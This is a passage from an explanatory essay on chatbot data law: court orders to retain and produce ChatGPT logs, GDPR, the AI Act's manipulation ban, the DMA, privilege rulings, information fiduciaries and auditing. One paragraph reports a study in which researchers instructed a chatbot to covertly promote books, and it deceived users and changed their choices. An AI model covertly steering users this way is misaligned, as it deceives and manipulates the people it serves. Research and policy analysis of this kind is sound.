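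OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months, but it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. Its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days has an exception for legal obligations, so keeping them did not break that promise.

The second dispute was about handing over logs. The news organizations wanted 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. She declined to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

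Wang thought the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and an order limiting who could see the logs would protect users well enough. The lawyers and experts may use the conversations only for the lawsuit. But AOL's logs had no names either, and a pasted resignation letter can identify its author even after software removes the obvious details.

The orders also show how a provider can lose exclusive control of its knowledge. The news organizations had a right to 20 million conversations, about 800 times as many as the independent AI Observatory had collected. They had that right only because OpenAI had kept the conversations, and no promise to users could have removed it.

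### Data protection and anonymous facts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers collection and profiles thoroughly. A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, must state its purposes, and must not keep the data longer than those purposes require. People can object to the use of their data for direct marketing. They can also ask for a copy of their data, which is how Dash and colleagues obtained ChatGPT's memory entries.

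The regulation also covers inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data is sensitive if it indirectly reveals something sensitive, as when a spouse's name reveals a person's sexual orientation. A note saying that the woman with the resignation letter distrusts her own motives is therefore personal data, whether she said so or the model inferred it.

The GDPR does not cover anonymous information. Information counts as anonymous if no one could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. A statement such as "questions about severance pay rose 20% among car workers" clearly qualifies. The provider can use it to set prices, plan a product or prepare for a meeting with a minister, and data protection law does not restrict these uses.

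To produce statistics about its users, a provider has to process their conversations, which are personal data, so the GDPR applies to that step. But the GDPR treats statistical use as compatible with the purpose the company originally collected the data for, provided there are safeguards. European regulators advised in 2013 that this can include commercial market research. The main limit is that the company shouldn't use the results to make decisions about particular individuals. That still leaves most of the advantage of knowing a population pattern, which comes from decisions about everyone at once.

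The United States has no general federal privacy law, but California's privacy law has a similar exemption for aggregated and de-identified information. Without such exemptions, a hospital couldn't easily publish how many patients it treats. The exemptions also encourage companies to remove names, which protects individuals.

Trained models are harder to classify. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely someone is to extract personal data from it. A reward model trained on users' conversations would pass this test if nobody could recover any individual's words from it, even if it was very good at changing people's minds. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators may order the company to delete it.

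### Banning manipulation

The EU's AI Act regulates the use of AI more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if three more conditions hold:

1. The technique materially distorts people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
2. It causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
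3. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.

Causing the distortion is enough, even if the company didn't intend it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The condition about harm excludes a lot. When Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro told a chatbot to promote certain books and hide its intent, it deceived people and changed what many of them chose. They ended up with a different cheap book, which is hardly significant harm. The same method applied to mortgages could cost a family thousands of euros and would be much easier to punish. Between these cases, an assistant might cost ten million people €3 each. Because the condition mentions harm to a group, a regulator could argue for adding up the losses, but a company would argue that nobody had suffered significantly.

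Political persuasion fits even less well. If a model argues for a tax with a stream of facts, some of them wrong, it is hard to say that the model has impaired anyone's ability to decide, or that supporting the tax harms them. A lower threshold might ban ordinary advertising and campaigning, which is a reason for setting it high. The Act separately classes AI intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight but no ban.

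An older EU directive on unfair commercial practices fills part of the gap. It prohibits misleading practices that would lead an average consumer to buy something they otherwise wouldn't, even if the harm isn't significant. A provider that secretly let a sponsor influence its chatbot's answers would probably violate it. The directive applies only to commerce, so it doesn't cover a provider that slants its chatbot's answers about regulation.

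### The Digital Markets Act and AI assistants

The Digital Markets Act's ban on using business users' data to compete with them is one of the few rules that cover patterns across many users, but it applies only to services the European Commission has designated. Dinneen and Vagle considered AI services to be outside the act.

The gap may lie more in which services the Commission has designated than in the act's text. The act lists "virtual assistants", which it defines as software that processes questions or tasks and uses them to give access to other services or control devices. A chatbot that books travel and opens other apps seems to fit this definition. But the Commission's first designations, in September 2023, covered 22 services from six companies, and none was a virtual assistant.

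Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are among those companies, so the act already restricts what they can do with some of the data connected to their assistants. Meta, for example, needs a user's consent to combine her personal data from Facebook with her data from a separate service. OpenAI has no such duty, although it has fewer other services whose data it could combine.

Even this rule mostly protects users from being profiled. In May 2025 a consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram together. The court refused. In its preliminary view, Meta was not "combining" data in the sense of the act, because it wasn't linking information about any individual user. If other courts agree, a designated company could still train AI on data from all its services together, as long as it doesn't link each user's data across them.

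### Whether a chat can be privileged

In the United States, legal privilege can keep conversations with a lawyer out of court. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to prepare documents about his defense and later gave them to his lawyers. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that prosecutors could use the documents. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer, that Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to consult it, and that Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on his inputs and disclose them to the authorities.

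A federal magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, reached a different result in the same month. A woman representing herself in an employment case had used ChatGPT to prepare it, and her opponent demanded the material. Patti held that it was protected as work product, which is material prepared for a lawsuit. A person usually loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it likely to reach one, and Patti considered ChatGPT a tool, not a person to whom she had disclosed the material.

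Differences in the law and the facts explain some of the apparent conflict between the rulings. Attorney–client privilege depends on confidentiality, while work product protection depends mainly on keeping the material from the other side. The plaintiff in Patti's case also represented herself, whereas Heppner had lawyers, who played no part in what he wrote. Neither decision binds other courts.

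If the woman with the resignation letter later sued her employer, its lawyers could ask for her chats, including the one in which she suspected she was only angry with one manager. Neither kind of privilege would normally cover them, because she wasn't preparing a lawsuit when she wrote them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that people's conversations with AI should be protected like conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege would limit what courts and opponents can get, but it wouldn't by itself stop OpenAI from learning from the conversations or using them to choose advertisements.

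### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers can't use their clients' secrets against them, regardless of the terms of any contract. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some digital companies should have similar duties. A fiduciary must act in the interest of a person who has entrusted them with something.

Balkin compared digital companies to professionals. A professional's clients have to reveal sensitive information to get help and can't easily check how it's used, and the professional invites their trust. Balkin concluded that companies in the same position should owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's. A company could still make money from data and show advertisements, but it couldn't encourage people to trust it and then use what they revealed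 to manipulate or harm them.

One of the abuses Balkin had in mind was a hypothetical from Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, in which Facebook reminds only one party's supporters to vote. A duty of loyalty would forbid this even though it involves no leak or lie. Balkin also thought the approach would survive a free-speech challenge under the US Constitution, because courts have long accepted rules on what professionals may do with clients' information.

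Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to be loyal to the corporation and its shareholders. If a company earns its money by collecting data and holding people's attention, its shareholders benefit from the same practices that harm its users, so a director can't be loyal to both groups. Khan and Pozen expected either that users would lose whenever the two interests clashed, or that courts would interpret the duty to users so weakly that it changed nothing.

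They also rejected the comparison with doctors, whose income doesn't usually depend on exploiting patients' secrets. They feared that a vague duty would make dominant companies look respectable and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as breaking those companies up or banning some kinds of advertising.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors' duties to shareholders have always operated within the law. A director who makes a factory obey pollution limits doesn't betray the company's shareholders, even if polluting would earn them more. If a statute created a duty to users, obeying it would likewise be part of running the company lawfully. He accepted that some businesses would have to change how they make money, and saw no reason a country couldn't also enforce competition law.

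This answers the legal objection well. The practical objection remains, because managers under pressure to increase revenue will interpret "loyalty" as narrowly as they can, and users will rarely find out. A provider funded by subscriptions has less reason to work against its users than one that needs advertising revenue to grow.

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects. That weakens Khan and Pozen's premise a little. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so users gain no right to do so.

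The comparison with professionals is more convincing for chatbots than it was for Facebook, because people ask chatbots for legal and medical advice. The duty would also cover some uses of patterns found across many users. For example, a provider might study thousands of conversations to learn which arguments stop people from resigning, then sell the findings to employers. It would be using its users' confidences against them, even if it revealed nothing about any individual.

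It would be less help to someone who has never used a chatbot but receives one of those employers' letters. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that data law wrongly concentrates on the relationship between a company and the person who supplied the data. Companies value data largely because they can use it to learn about other people like that person, who have made no agreement with anyone.

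Balkin also wanted the duties to follow the data to whoever receives it next, which would have settled much of the argument over Character.AI. In 2018, Senator Brian Schatz introduced a bill along these lines, the Data Care Act, but Congress has not passed it.

### Auditing what providers ask of their data

| Rule | Collection | Individual profiles | Population patterns | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
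| Consumer privacy policies | Describe it, with some opt-outs | Users can often view or delete memories | Allow them | Broad purposes, which the company can change |
| Standard business contracts | Limit training, and sometimes retention | Restrict them | Disputed | List what is allowed |
| EU data protection law | Covered | Covered, including inferences | Mostly free once anonymous | Covered for personal data |
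| AI Act's ban on manipulation | No | No | No | Covered if significant harm is likely |
| Digital Markets Act, for designated services | Limits combining data | Covered | Covered for business users' data | Bars competing with business users by means of it |
| Legal privilege | No | No | No | Only as evidence |
| Balkin's duty of loyalty, if enacted | Little | Covered | Covered when used against users | Covered |

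King and colleagues propose a federal privacy law, training only on the chats of people who opt in, and automatic filtering of personal details. These measures would strengthen the first two columns, but a provider that followed all their advice could still count what its users worry about.

Anonymous totals can do serious harm. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army remove them from the West Coast. The tables contained no names. In 2004 it emerged that the Bureau had also given the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by zip code. After an outcry, the Bureau began to require a senior official's approval before preparing tables on sensitive groups for law enforcement or intelligence agencies. The new rule dealt with who requested the tables and why, and the Bureau still published its ordinary statistics.

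A similar rule for AI providers could let them analyze conversations in aggregate to keep the service running, detect misuse, improve the model and publish research. It could forbid them from using such analysis to trade shares, lobby officials, influence an election or compete with the customers whose data they are analyzing. Providers would have to record the purpose of each analysis and the name of the employee who ordered it, so there would at least be a record if someone tried to find out what officials in a particular ministry were worried about.

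Users may not demand such a rule. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared the users' conversations. People found the sharing more acceptable if they had consented or if the data was anonymous and free of personal details. It made no detectable difference whether the purpose was research or advertising, or whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company. None of the scenarios involved lobbying or competition, and Tran and colleagues caution that their study may not have tested the distinctions people care about.

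Limits on how a company may use data depend on someone checking that it complies, and independent audits have a mixed record. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to have an outside assessor review its privacy controls every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that these controls had worked effectively over the previous two years, although Facebook had learned during that time that Aleksandr Kogan had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica. PwC was working for Facebook and relied partly on what Facebook told it.

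The audits of Meta's sealed servers went better because the auditors could test the code themselves. Auditors could check in much the same way whether a provider deletes logs on time or excludes opted-out chats from training. It is harder to check why a provider runs a particular analysis. The record of an analysis of what small businesses dislike about a new AI law would look the same whether the purpose was product research or preparation for lobbying.

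Random sampling also has limits, because it is much better at catching repeated abuse than a single case. Suppose a provider's staff run 10,000 analyses a year and an auditor examines 200 at random. If ten of the 10,000 were for a forbidden purpose, the auditor would have about an 18% chance of picking at least one of them. If 50 were, the chance would be about 64%. The auditor would catch more by concentrating on sensitive subjects, such as government departments, elections and the provider's own competitors.

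An auditor chosen by a regulator, with access to the records and a duty to report problems, would not be in PwC's position. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and search engines, though the companies hire the auditors. American regulators can also demand information directly from companies. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots work and how the companies use or share what users tell the chatbots.

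Audits would cost money, which would be hardest on small providers, and they would give more people access to sensitive records. Auditors could avoid much of that risk by reading the provider's questions and summaries instead of the conversations. Employees would still be important because some could tell auditors what the records leave out, such as why a colleague ordered an analysis, provided the law protects them when they do.
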